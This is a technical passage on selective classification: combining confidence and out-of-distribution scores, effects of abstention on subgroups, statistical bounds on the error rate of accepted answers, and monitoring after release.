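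In a synthetic test, *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* required a filter to accept at least 70 per cent of known inputs and at most 20 per cent of novel ones. Filtering by the density ratio alone met both requirements, with an error rate of 15.7 per cent on the accepted known inputs. The best combination of the density ratio and the chance of error lowered that rate to 13.3 per cent. Filtering by the chance of error alone could not meet both requirements at any threshold. The test used known distributions, so these figures show what the rule can achieve with perfect information.

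Narasimhan and colleagues explain that a classifier's confidence (MSP) can't substitute for the density ratio, because the classifier divides all its probability among the classes it knows. Suppose a photograph has a 9 per cent chance of showing a cat, a 1 per cent chance of showing a dog and a 90 per cent chance of showing something else. A perfect cat-and-dog classifier would give "cat" a probability of 90 per cent, because a cat is nine times as likely as a dog. When all known classes are equally likely, MSP stays the same however likely the unknown class is.

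### Estimating the density ratio

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that no method can learn the best rule for every possible novel distribution from training data alone. They turn to unlabelled inputs recorded in use, which contain an unknown mixture of familiar and novel ones. If m(x) is the density of the recordings, then m(x) = π · q(x) + (1 − π) · p(x), and so:

q(x)/p(x) = [m(x)/p(x) − (1 − π)] / π

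A classifier trained to tell recorded inputs from training inputs can estimate m(x)/p(x). In the example, photographs like the fox would be 1.2 times as dense in the recordings as in the training data. The formula then gives (1.2 − 0.8)/0.2 = 2, the ratio in the table.

Franc and colleagues report that their method, POSCOD, did better than existing OOD detectors on the joint task. But it assumes that the familiar part of the recordings has the same mix as the training data. If a hospital starts sending more patients from one familiar group, that group's density in the recordings rises, and the formula counts the increase as evidence of novelty.

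An earlier method avoids recordings altogether. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, observed that a filter may safely confuse novel inputs with known inputs that the model gets wrong, because the system should refuse both. What it must avoid is confusing the model's right and wrong answers on known inputs. Their method, SIRC, therefore starts from MSP and adjusts it with a second score s, which tends to be lower for foreign inputs:

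refusal score = (1 − MSP) · (1 + exp(−b(s − a)))

The constants a and b come from known data. For clearly familiar inputs, the exponential is close to zero, so the score is almost 1 − MSP. As s falls, the score rises. But a novel input on which the model is almost certain can still get a low score, because SIRC multiplies where the best rule adds. If 1 − MSP is 0.0001, even multiplying it by 100 raises the score only to 0.01. Franc and colleagues prove that SIRC falls short of the best rule when both scores are ideal, though they agree that it performs very well with real ones.

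### Which scores rank errors best

Before researchers combined scores, they looked for a single score that would work on every kind of input. Jaeger and colleagues ran the first broad comparison in 2022, testing a dozen scores on six image collections. The tests included ordinary images, corrupted images, unseen varieties of known classes, and new classes. No published method beat MSP across all of these kinds of images.

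The next table compares MSP with the Mahalanobis distance, a leading OOD score, on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. Each figure is the AURC, the error rate averaged over all coverages.

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
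| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The distance score performed better on two of the three collections of new classes and worse everywhere else, with the largest gap on unseen varieties of known classes. For the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed the images of known classes that the network misclassified, so those results don't penalise a score for missing in-distribution errors.

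Scores designed to find errors were also inconsistent. ConfidNet trains an extra network to predict how much probability the classifier gives to the true class. Compared with MSP on the same convolutional network, it lowered the AURC from 1.0 to 0.5 per cent for ordinary tumour images but raised it from 6.2 to 14.3 per cent for wildlife photographs.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding error can make MSP perform worse. When a network is very confident, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of its top probabilities to exactly 1, so MSP can't rank those inputs. On CIFAR-10, the transformer's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit ones. Some published improvements over MSP on such networks may therefore reflect rounding error in the MSP baseline. Engineers can avoid the problem by computing the probabilities in 64 bits.

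### Pairing a novelty score with MSP

Li, Sha and colleagues returned to the question in March 2026 with a system that accepts an input if its OOD score and its MSP each exceed a separate threshold. They paired MSP with many OOD scores, using CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as known data.

One of their measures, DS-F1, is the F1 score at the best pair of thresholds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. Here, precision is the share of accepted inputs that are known and correctly classified, and recall is the share of all known inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. The other measure, DS-AURC, is their adaptation of AURC and also uses the best thresholds. The table gives the best result any partner achieved on each measure.

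| Known data and novel inputs | F1, MSP alone | F1, best pair | AURC, MSP alone | AURC, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near OOD | 67.4 | 67.7 | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100, far OOD | 57.0 | 59.2 | 36.8% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, near OOD | 70.6 | 70.7 | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet, far OOD | 79.1 | 79.6 | 9.8% | 7.7% |

The second score noticeably improved AURC with far-OOD inputs. With near-OOD inputs, F1 hardly changed, and the largest improvement in AURC was 1.5 percentage points, on ImageNet.

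On CIFAR-100, GRAM was the best score to combine with MSP for far-OOD inputs, even though it separates a network's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Used alone, GRAM did very badly, with an AURC of 55 per cent. The combination worked because GRAM picked up differences that MSP missed, while MSP provided the ranking of right and wrong answers.

Li, Sha and colleagues prove that using two scores never does worse than using one on their measures. This is because they choose the thresholds on the test set itself, and the options include an OOD threshold so low that every input passes, which leaves MSP as the only filter. The best pair therefore cannot do worse than MSP alone, even if the second score is random noise. In deployment, a badly chosen second threshold can make results worse.

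They also ran a fairer test, in which they chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10 and applied them to CIFAR-100 test images mixed with handwritten digits. The OOD score was ReAct, which caps unusually large activations inside the network. The pair still did best, with an F1 of 26.0 against 24.4 for MSP alone and 24.9 for ReAct alone, though on one network and one combination of datasets. Thresholds chosen on the test set would have given the pair 31.9, so carrying the thresholds over to a new kind of input lowered its F1 by 5.9 points, more than the 1.1 points it gained over ReAct alone.

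Rules that merge two scores into one number don't get this advantage, which comes from searching over pairs, and their results are mixed. In the same experiments, a version of SIRC lowered the AURC on CIFAR-100 from 36.8 to 35.5 per cent with far-OOD inputs and from 20.3 to 19.9 per cent with near-OOD inputs. On ImageNet, it raised the AURC by about half a percentage point for both kinds of input. The CIFAR-100 network was convolutional, like the networks on which Xia and Bouganis reported consistent success, while the ImageNet network was a transformer.

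### What a feature distance can add

Shin and Kim asked in October 2026 why feature distances so rarely find errors better than MSP, even though the distances use far more information. The transformer they studied most closely represents each image with 768 features. MSP reduces these to one number, so for any given image, small changes to the features in 767 independent directions leave MSP almost unchanged, while a distance can reflect changes in all of them.

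However, a distance mostly measures how well an image fits one class and not another, which already determines MSP. Shin and Kim tested this by varying the design of a distance score one choice at a time. Measuring the distance to training images of the predicted class, instead of to all training images, raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the distance was the only score. When they combined the distance with MSP, the same choice added only about 0.2 points on average.

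The useful part was what remained after they removed the main directions of variation in the features. Their detector, CANARY, works in four steps:

1. It finds the 512 directions along which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and subtracts them from the new image's features. The remainder is called the residual.
2. It measures the distance from this residual to that of the 100th nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class.
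3. It converts the distance and the MSP into percentiles, by comparing each with its values on validation images that the network classified correctly.
4. It adds the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight chosen on clean validation images.

Comparing an image with its predicted class made little difference for synthetic blur or noise. It mattered more for natural shifts such as ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks often misclassify. On such shifts, using a distance to the whole training set could make the combined score worse than MSP.

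Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 shifts each: 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, ImageNet-A, and artistic renditions of ImageNet's classes. CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 of the 385 cases on excess AURC, which is the AURC minus the lowest value that any ranking of the same model's answers could reach. On AUROC, it did so in 379 cases, and its largest loss was 0.0002. The better version of SIRC matched or beat MSP in 289 cases, and its AUROC fell by as much as 0.039.

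The gains were small where MSP already ranked errors well. On the main transformer, excess AURC fell from 5.82 to 5.78 percentage points. On EfficientNet-B4, where MSP ranked errors less well, it fell from 8.75 to 7.80, but the share of inputs that were both wrong and accepted, averaged over all coverages, fell only from 15.5 to 15.3 per cent. The tuned weight on MSP was also higher on the strongest networks (95 per cent) than on EfficientNet-B4 (70 per cent).

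To check that this pattern came from the quality of MSP, Shin and Kim compared two versions of the same transformer that differed only in their final training. The version with the weaker MSP gained 0.42 percentage points of AUROC and the other gained 0.08. An engineer can therefore use clean validation data to judge whether the extra score is likely to help.

All 385 cases use ImageNet's classes, so the count is evidence about errors under covariate shift but not about new classes. CANARY also misses images that look entirely typical of the wrong class, because nothing in their residuals is unusual. On CIFAR-100, a different feature-based score had a higher average AUROC than CANARY, but that score did much worse than MSP on some ImageNet networks.

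### Why the ranking falls short of the ideal

A perfect correctness score would rank all of a model's right answers above all its wrong ones. A model with accuracy A could then answer a share A of inputs without error, and at any higher coverage φ its accuracy would be A/φ. The runway detector was right on 79.8 per cent of images. At the output check's coverage of 89.4 per cent, a perfect ranking would have given an error rate of 10.7 per cent, whereas the measured rate was 18.1 per cent.

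Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, attribute the gap between real and perfect filters to five sources. The first is that some inputs have no certain answer, so even the best model would get some of them wrong. This is the only source that cannot be remedied. The second is that the model may be too simple for the task, and the third is that the score may rank the model's answers badly. The fourth is a small validation set, which adds chance variation to the threshold and to the measured error rate. The fifth combines imperfect training with shift between training and use. In their experiments, larger networks narrowed the gap, while noisier labels or stronger shift widened it.

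Engineers often try to improve a confidence score by calibrating it, so that answers with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Many calibration methods apply an increasing function to the score, which keeps the answers in the same order. For example, calibration might change confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 to 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60. A system that accepts the two highest-scoring answers would accept the same two as before, so this kind of calibration doesn't change the error rate among accepted answers at any given coverage.

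Calibration does matter to someone who applies Chow's rule with a fixed refusal cost. If that cost is 0.1, the system would accept the first two answers at their original confidences but reject the last two after calibration. Calibration therefore helps an engineer choose a point on the risk-coverage curve but cannot improve the curve.

Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides all the logits by a constant before computing the probabilities. It can change the ranking a little, because the division affects an answer with one strong rival differently from an answer with many weak ones. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling made three networks much better calibrated but hardly changed the gap. Histogram binning, which gives every score within a range the same value, can make the ranking worse by creating ties.

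Improving the ranking requires new information about individual inputs. In one study's comparison, the largest improvement came from averaging five separately trained networks, which can give different answers for an input even when each is confident. The study also describes a useful diagnostic: the engineer trains a second model to predict whether the first model's answers are right. If the second model identifies mistakes better than the first model's confidence does, the ranking can be improved.

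### Unequal effects on subgroups

A correctness score can lower the average error rate and still make the answers worse for some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones and colleagues found that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups while doing so. This risk is greatest when a model relies on a misleading cue, as with the coloured digits. On the minority of inputs that lack the cue, the model may be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

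Consider an invented example with 900 inputs from a majority group and 100 from a minority group.

| | Majority | Minority | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before filtering | 45 of 900 (5.0%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 75 of 1,000 (7.5%) |
| Wrong answers refused | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Right answers refused | 85 | 28 | 113 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 15 of 785 (1.9%) | 24 of 66 (36%) | 39 of 851 (4.6%) |

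The overall error rate falls by more than a third, but the minority group's error rate rises from 30 to 36 per cent. For the minority group, the filter refuses 20 per cent of wrong answers and 40 per cent of right ones, so it does worse than refusing at random. It also sends about a third of the minority group's inputs to the fallback, compared with 13 per cent of the majority's.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, so abstention can amplify existing disparities. This doesn't always happen. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how students will answer questions. When the models abstained on 20 per cent of predictions overall, the rate was between 19 and 22 per cent for every gender group. It rose with age, from 15 to 18 per cent in the younger school years to between 22 and 29 per cent in the older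 ones. The paper attributes this rise to harder mathematics questions and does not count it as unfair. Similar abstention rates show that groups receive answers about equally often, but not that the accepted answers are equally accurate, so an audit also needs the error rate on accepted answers for each group.

Jones and colleagues found that abstention can work well when a model starts with equal accuracy across groups. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) describes the training method they used to make accuracy more equal. The method concentrates on the group with the highest error, so the groups must already be identified. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that most fairness tests cover only broad groups and miss differences between smaller ones. For tasks with two possible answers, it proposes abstaining only where the data contain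 enough evidence to rule out both answers as a consistent prediction for a subgroup. The model would then not abstain on a small group with little data merely because it is unsure.

### One score or two, and in which order

MSP alone is a sensible default when novel inputs are rare or closely resemble the training data. In those cases a second score adds little, and it requires another threshold that can be set wrongly. Averaging several networks, or training a better one, may reduce accepted errors more than a second score would. A novelty score is more useful when inputs very unlike the training data, such as images from a broken camera, are likely or would cause serious harm. The GRAM results suggest choosing a second score that detects something MSP misses, even if that score ranks errors badly by itself.

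With two fixed thresholds, the order of the checks doesn't affect which inputs the system accepts, since each input has to pass both. The order does affect the amount of computation, because starting with a check that uses only the input can avoid running the model on inputs that fail it. Running the distribution check first also lets the system treat the two kinds of refusal differently. It might send an ambiguous photograph to a person, and treat a run of out-of-distribution photographs as a sign that the camera needs repair.

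Engineers should choose the two thresholds together. If each check accepts 95 per cent of known inputs and they reject inputs independently, the pair accepts only about 90 per cent. The correctness threshold also has to suit the inputs that have already passed the distribution check.

Two separate thresholds still can't reproduce the best rule, because they don't account for how moderate doubts add up. The next example uses three more photographs for the cat-and-dog classifier, with the same costs as before.

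| Photograph | r | q/p | r + 0.2 · q/p | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dim picture of a common cat | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.17 | Answer |
| A clear picture of a rare breed of dog | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.15 | Answer |
| A dim picture of a rare breed of dog | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.27 | Refuse |

Accepting the first photograph requires a threshold on r above 0.15, and accepting the second requires a threshold on the density ratio above 0.7. The third photograph then passes both thresholds. A weighted sum of r and the density ratio makes all three decisions correctly.

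In the cost-based rule, the weight in the sum depends on the share of novel inputs, which the engineer may not know. Franc and colleagues offer a version that doesn't require this share. The engineer decides what share t of known inputs the system must accept, and how much importance α, between 0 and 1, to give to accepting novel inputs as opposed to making errors on known ones. The weight is then α · t/(1 − α), or 0.9 if both concerns count equally and the system must accept 90 per cent of known inputs. The engineer must still estimate the density ratio. Without recordings from use or examples of novel inputs, an OOD score is only a proxy for it, and a theoretically better way of combining the scores may not make up for a poor estimate.

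## Bounding the accepted error rate with labelled samples

A correctness score ranks inputs, but the engineer still has to set a threshold and show that the accepted answers are reliable enough. With enough labels, the engineer can measure the error rate among accepted answers and also put an upper bound on the true rate, with known confidence.

### A filter that is already fixed

Suppose the model, the filter and the threshold are settled. The engineer draws n accepted inputs at random, labels them and counts k wrong answers. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the rate b that solves:

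Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed from j = 0 to k

The left side is the chance of finding k or fewer errors if the true rate were b. With δ = 0.05, a true rate above b would produce k or fewer errors less than 5 per cent of the time, so the engineer can exclude such rates with 95 per cent confidence. For example, 3 errors in 300 labelled inputs give a measured rate of 1 per cent and a bound of about 2.6 per cent.

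If no answer in the sample is wrong, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, and at 95 per cent confidence b is roughly 3/n. So 300 right answers with no errors support a bound of about 1 per cent. The next table gives sample sizes for lower rates.

| Rate to be shown, at 95% confidence | Labels needed if no answer is wrong | Labels needed for an 80% chance of success if the true rate is half as high |
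|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 1,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 19,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 190,000 |

The sample sizes in the middle column are optimistic because they assume that no errors are found. Even if a filter's true error rate is half the target, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of that size is only 22 per cent. The sample sizes in the last column allow for about a dozen errors.

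Very low error rates are impractical to verify. At a minute per label, 30,000 labels take 500 hours. The labels also have to be more reliable than the model. A reviewer who mislabels one answer in 1,000 would report about 30 errors among 30,000 right answers, which would hide a true error rate of 0.01 per cent.

The number of labels needed also depends on the formula used for the bound. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) compared nine families of bounds. Hoeffding's inequality, a common one, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the measured rate, however low that rate is. When the sample contains no errors, showing that the error rate is at most 1 per cent takes about 15,000 labels with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 299 with the exact bound.

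### Choosing the threshold on the same labels

Most engineers also want to use the labels to choose the threshold. They try several thresholds on the calibration set, the labelled examples set aside for this purpose, and keep the one that accepts the most inputs while meeting the target error rate. But the more thresholds they try, the more likely it is that one appears to meet the target by luck. With 20 independent bounds at 95 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one is too low could reach 64 per cent.

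Geifman and El-Yaniv deal with this in an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR):

1. Sort the m calibration examples by correctness score.
2. Set the threshold at the middle example of the range still under consideration, and count the errors among the examples it accepts.
3. Compute the exact bound with δ/k in place of δ, where k = ⌈log₂ m⌉ is the number of thresholds the search will try.
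4. If the bound is below the target, move towards accepting more. Otherwise move towards accepting fewer.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the search has tried k thresholds, then return the last one with its bound.

Each of the k bounds has at most a δ/k chance of being too low, so the chance that any of them is too low is at most δ. Splitting δ this way is called a Bonferroni correction. Halving the range each time keeps k small, so 5,000 examples require only 13 thresholds. The last threshold tested may not meet the target, so the engineer should check its bound.

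In one test, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target error rate of 1 per cent and δ = 0.001 for a network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 93.5 per cent accuracy. The chosen threshold accepted 78.6 per cent of separate test images, of which 0.92 per cent were misclassified. The published bound of 0.99 per cent seems too low. The published percentages imply 31 errors among 3,911 accepted calibration images, which gives an exact bound of about 1.5 per cent at the stated confidence. Even at 95 per cent confidence, with no correction for the threshold search, the bound would be about 1.1 per cent. The test result is still a good measurement of the error rate, but it doesn't establish the 1 per cent guarantee.

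*Learn then Test* (2021) describes fixed-sequence testing, which avoids splitting δ. The engineer orders the thresholds before looking at any labels, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can approve a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one in the sequence, which has a probability of at most δ. Basu found that, for requests to a personal assistant with a 10 per cent target, fixed-sequence testing raised guaranteed coverage to 94.0 per cent, from 73.8 per cent with splitting, when both methods used Hoeffding's inequality.

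Basu counted errors as a share of all requests. When errors are counted as a share of accepted requests instead, a sequence of tests that begins with the strictest threshold can fail immediately, because that threshold accepts so few calibration examples. A 5 per cent target at 95 per cent confidence requires at least 59 accepted examples, even if none is wrong. The engineer should therefore begin with a threshold that accepts comfortably more than 59, which can be chosen from the scores alone.

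None of this limits how many inputs the filter rejects. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) therefore require a certificate to guarantee a minimum coverage, the share of inputs accepted, as well as a maximum error rate. Estimating the error rate requires labels, but coverage can be estimated from unlabelled inputs collected in use. When they calibrated a question-answering system on one collection and applied it to questions about news articles, the procedure could not certify any threshold and returned a refusal instead of a certificate.

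A vendor might claim that some permitted threshold accepts 90 per cent of inputs with at most 10 per cent errors. A buyer who doubts this has to show that every permitted threshold fails, because the vendor could otherwise pick another. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026) explain in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* that testing them all needs no Bonferroni correction. If the claim is true, some threshold meets it, and the buyer can wrongly reject the claim only by wrongly rejecting that threshold.

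A wider choice of rules still makes the claim harder to refute, because the rule that performs best on any sample does so partly by luck. If a rule may accept up to K separate ranges of scores and must reach coverage κ, the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to K(1 − κ)/κ. The factor (1 − κ)/κ is 1 at 50 per cent coverage and 1/9 at 90 per cent, so the buyer needs far fewer extra labels for a wider choice of rules when the vendor promises high coverage.

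### Target, bound and observed rate

Gogulapati's ShiftGuard experiment compared five correctness scores on one CIFAR-10 classifier, with 21 candidate thresholds for each score and calibration sets of 250, 500 and 1,000 images. That makes 315 combinations, so each bound used δ = 0.05/315, or about 0.00016.

For the score based on entropy, with 1,000 calibration images, the figures were:

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
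|---|---|---|
| Target | 5% | The engineer's requirement |
| Measured rate in calibration | 1.8% | 15 errors among 846 accepted images |
| Upper bound | 4.03% | The exact bound, corrected for 315 combinations |
| Observed rate in testing | 2.05% | 174 errors among 8,482 accepted images |

The test coverage was 84.82 per cent. The bound justifies using the threshold, and the observed rate is a separate measurement that could have been above or below the bound. Much of the gap between 1.8 per cent and the bound of 4.03 per cent comes from considering so many combinations. For a single rule chosen in advance, the same 15 errors would have given a bound of about 2.7 per cent.

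The next table shows how the share of test images accepted under the 5 per cent target depended on the number of labels.

| Score | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 70.84% | 80.56% | 84.82% |
| Distance to the centre of the predicted class | not certified | not certified | 61.96% |
| Top probability, entropy and distance combined | not certified | 67.67% | 80.61% |

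With δ this small, a rule needs at least 171 accepted calibration images without a single error to meet the 5 per cent target. Out of 250 images, the 171 that the score ranks most reliable must all be classified correctly. Entropy ranked errors well enough to achieve this. The distance score did not, since among the 70 per cent of test images it ranked most reliable, about 2 per cent were wrong. A weaker score is therefore at its greatest disadvantage when labels are scarce, because a few badly ranked errors can rule out every threshold.

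The experiment used one training run and only clean images. Gogulapati also tried a 10 per cent target, but the classifier was wrong on 7.08 per cent of all test images, so it would have met that target without a filter.

### Conformal risk control

All these bounds hold with high probability for the particular threshold that the engineer ends up with. Conformal risk control offers a weaker guarantee and usually allows higher coverage. In the version by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, the engineer picks the loosest threshold that satisfies:

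(errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the target, n is the number of calibration inputs (including refused ones), and an error is a wrong answer that the filter accepts. With 1,000 inputs and a 5 per cent target, the rule allows 49 errors. An exact 95 per cent bound for a fixed threshold would allow only 38.

The method guarantees that the expected error on the next input is at most α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this expectation is an average over both the calibration data and the next input. If 100 teams each calibrated a system on their own sample with α set to 5 per cent, the average of their true error rates would be at most 5 per cent, but many of the systems could be above it. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a tumour detector, with a 10 per cent target for the share of tumour missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the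 share missed averaged 9.87 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so it must have exceeded 10 per cent in many splits, though some of that spread comes from the limited size of the test sets.

A bound that holds on average over calibration samples suits an organisation that recalibrates often, because lucky and unlucky samples balance out. A team that calibrates once and uses the system for years has more reason to want a high-probability bound.

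The rule also limits the residual hazard, which is errors as a share of all inputs, rather than errors as a share of accepted inputs. If the filter accepts only 20 per cent of inputs, a 5 per cent residual hazard allows a quarter of the accepted answers to be wrong. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, recommend the residual hazard for a user with a fixed limit on total harm, and the error per accepted input for a user who wants to act only on low-risk answers. They provide methods for controlling both, and these guarantees also hold on average.

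The original method can't be applied directly to the accepted error rate. Its proof requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any input, but rejecting a correct answer raises the share of errors among the answers still accepted. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the error can exceed the target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) derives a correction from how much the result changes when one calibration example is left out. In a test with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a required accuracy of 90 per cent among accepted answers, the uncorrected method's accuracy was just below 90 per cent. A correction of 0.6 percentage points brought it slightly above the requirement. The size of the correction was estimated from resampled data, and nobody has yet proved that such estimates are large enough.

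### What breaks the guarantee

Both kinds of guarantee assume that calibration inputs and future inputs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any outcome. Independent draws from one stable source satisfy this assumption. It fails if the mix of inputs changes or if the correct answer for a given input changes, and the bound does not show when this has happened.

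Reusing labels can also break the guarantee, even when the data distribution stays the same. Suppose no threshold meets the target, so the team adjusts the score, tries again on the same labels and succeeds. The correction covered only the thresholds in the original plan, so it doesn't cover the second attempt. The team needs fresh labels, or a plan that counted every attempt in advance, as Gogulapati's did.

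Dependence between inputs is easier to overlook. A model that gets one video frame or image of a runway wrong will often get the next one wrong too. If each group contains m inputs and errors within a group have correlation ρ, n labels are worth only about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. The runway detector's 2,212 test images show 79 runways, an average of 28 per runway. If ρ were 0.2, for illustration, these images would be worth about 350 independent ones, and a binomial bound computed from all 2,212 would be much too tight. The usual remedy is to sample and split the data by runway, patient or day.

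### An audit of certified thresholds

*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) measures how often thresholds exceed their target error rates. It compares thresholds certified by a bound with the common shortcut of choosing the loosest threshold whose measured error rate meets the target. The certified thresholds had 90 per cent confidence, so they were allowed to exceed the target in 10 per cent of trials.

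On synthetic data with 200 calibration examples and a 5 per cent target, the shortcut exceeded the target in 49 to 73 per cent of trials. This is roughly as expected, because the shortcut picks a threshold whose measured rate is right at the limit. The certified thresholds never exceeded the target in 2,700 trials. On real scores from detectors of faulty machine sounds and AI-generated images, the shortcut failed in 20 to 68 per cent of random splits, and the certified thresholds failed in at most 2 per cent.

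The certified thresholds reduced coverage. With a 20 per cent target, the exact bound accepted only 10 per cent of inputs to the image detector. It accepted none for the sound detectors, because their scores barely distinguished faulty machines from normal ones.

To break exchangeability, Zhou and Wang then made six synthetic groups with different error rates and score ranges, calibrated on three and tested on the other three. The table gives the share of trials that exceeded the target.

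| Threshold | Random split | New groups in testing | New groups, strictest group threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bound, 5% target | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Exact bound, 10% target | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| Exact bound, 20% target | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| Shortcut, 10% target | 49% | 49% | 22% |

On the same data, the same bounds went from almost never failing to failing as much as 30 per cent of the time, so the new groups caused the failures, not the formula. With real images, the failures depended on which image generators the team held out for testing. At a 20 per cent target, the exact bound never failed when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators. It failed in 21 per cent of trials that included two, and in every trial that included all three.

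The last column shows a possible repair, in which the team computed a threshold for each calibration group and applied the strictest one to everyone. This reduced the failures, but coverage at the 10 per cent target fell from 62 to 2 per cent, and there is still no guarantee for groups missing from calibration. Zhou and Wang recommend that papers report how the data were split and how often repeated splits exceed the target. A single successful split is weak evidence, because even the shortcut succeeded about half the time.

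### Groups and single inputs

Even when every assumption holds, a bound on the average error rate allows much higher rates within small groups. If a group makes up a share w of accepted inputs and the overall bound is U, the group's error rate could be as high as U/w. Under ShiftGuard's bound of 4.03 per cent, the classifier could mislabel every image in a group that makes up 4 per cent of accepted images. Before filtering, that classifier recognised 97.1 per cent of automobiles but only 83.7 per cent of cats, and the certificate does not bound the error rate for either class separately.

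Bounding a group's error rate requires labelled inputs from that group. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 1 per cent takes 299 labelled inputs with no errors. If the group supplies one input in 100, a simple random sample would have to contain about 30,000 inputs to include that many, so sampling each group separately takes far less labelling. With ten groups, 95 per cent confidence that all the bounds hold together requires 528 such inputs per group, using a Bonferroni correction.

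*ShiftBench* compares methods for such group bounds. It measures positive predictive value, the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right. This equals one minus the accepted error rate if the system acts only on positive answers. Across 38 datasets, it recorded no false certifications in 19,600 trials that placed the true value right at the limit. This is reassuring about safety, but a method that used its full error allowance would have made a few, so the bounds are probably stricter than necessary and reject some groups that meet the limit. *ShiftBench* also warns that the lower bound from weighted conformal prediction, a relative of conformal risk control that reweights calibration data, may certify too readily when engineers use it to test a group.

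None of these methods can bound the risk of error for a single patient's input, however many inputs from other patients are labelled. An accepted error rate below 5 per cent describes only the filter's performance across many patients.

### Checking accepted answers after release

Since the bound depends on conditions staying the same, the team has to keep labelling accepted inputs after release. The simplest plan is to draw a fixed share of these inputs at random each day and send them to a reviewer who can't see the model's answers.

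Reviewers can check doubtful answers more often than others if they record each answer's chance of selection and divide each error they find by that chance. If they check half of the doubtful answers and 2 per cent of the rest, each error counts as 2 among the doubtful answers and 50 among the rest. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) shows that bounds can remain valid when audit rates change as results come in, provided that every answer keeps some minimum chance of selection. A lower minimum makes the bound wider, because a single error in an answer that was unlikely to be selected can shift the estimate a long way.

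Looking at the results every day calls for a sequential bound, like those Podkopaev and Ramdas use. The betting method that Basu describes can be adapted into a simple alarm. To test whether the error rate is still at most 5 per cent, the team starts a running score at 1 and updates it with each labelled answer:

- wrong answer: multiply by 1.95
- right answer: multiply by 0.95

At an error rate of exactly 5 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however many answers the team checks. If the true rate has doubled to 10 per cent, the score reaches 20 after about 150 labels on average, which takes about a week for a team that checks 20 answers a day. A system that gives 10,000 answers a day would make more than 3,000 extra errors in that time, which is a reason to audit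 more where errors do serious harm.

During a long good period, the score shrinks towards zero and then takes a long time to recover. The team can avoid this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but a false alarm will then happen eventually, so the alarm level has to be higher. A level of 10,000 gives at least 10,000 labels between false alarms on average, and the score reaches it about 450 labels after the error rate rises to 10 per cent. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a method for monitoring credit models, also relies on restarts. The team may need fewer labels if it uses predictions to choose which inputs to check. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which audits the labels in a fixed dataset this way, typically reached its target precision with substantially fewer checks than competing methods.

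The team should decide before release what an alarm will trigger. If errors are dangerous, the safe response is to send all inputs to the fallback until someone finds the cause. If errors are only expensive, a stricter threshold may be enough until then, although the team has not yet certified its error rate. A jump in the refusal rate is also worth investigating, and the team can detect one without labels. Tests for harmful shift can help find the cause. If the errors come from one hospital or one camera, the team may only need to refuse inputs from that source.

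To recalibrate, the team needs new labels from current conditions. The audit labels that triggered the alarm are a poor substitute, since some of them predate the change and the team has already looked at them. The team also has to recalibrate after retraining the model. If no threshold meets the target on the new labels at a useful coverage, the team has to improve the model or the score, or stop using the model's answers.

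## What can be guaranteed when the new distribution is unknown

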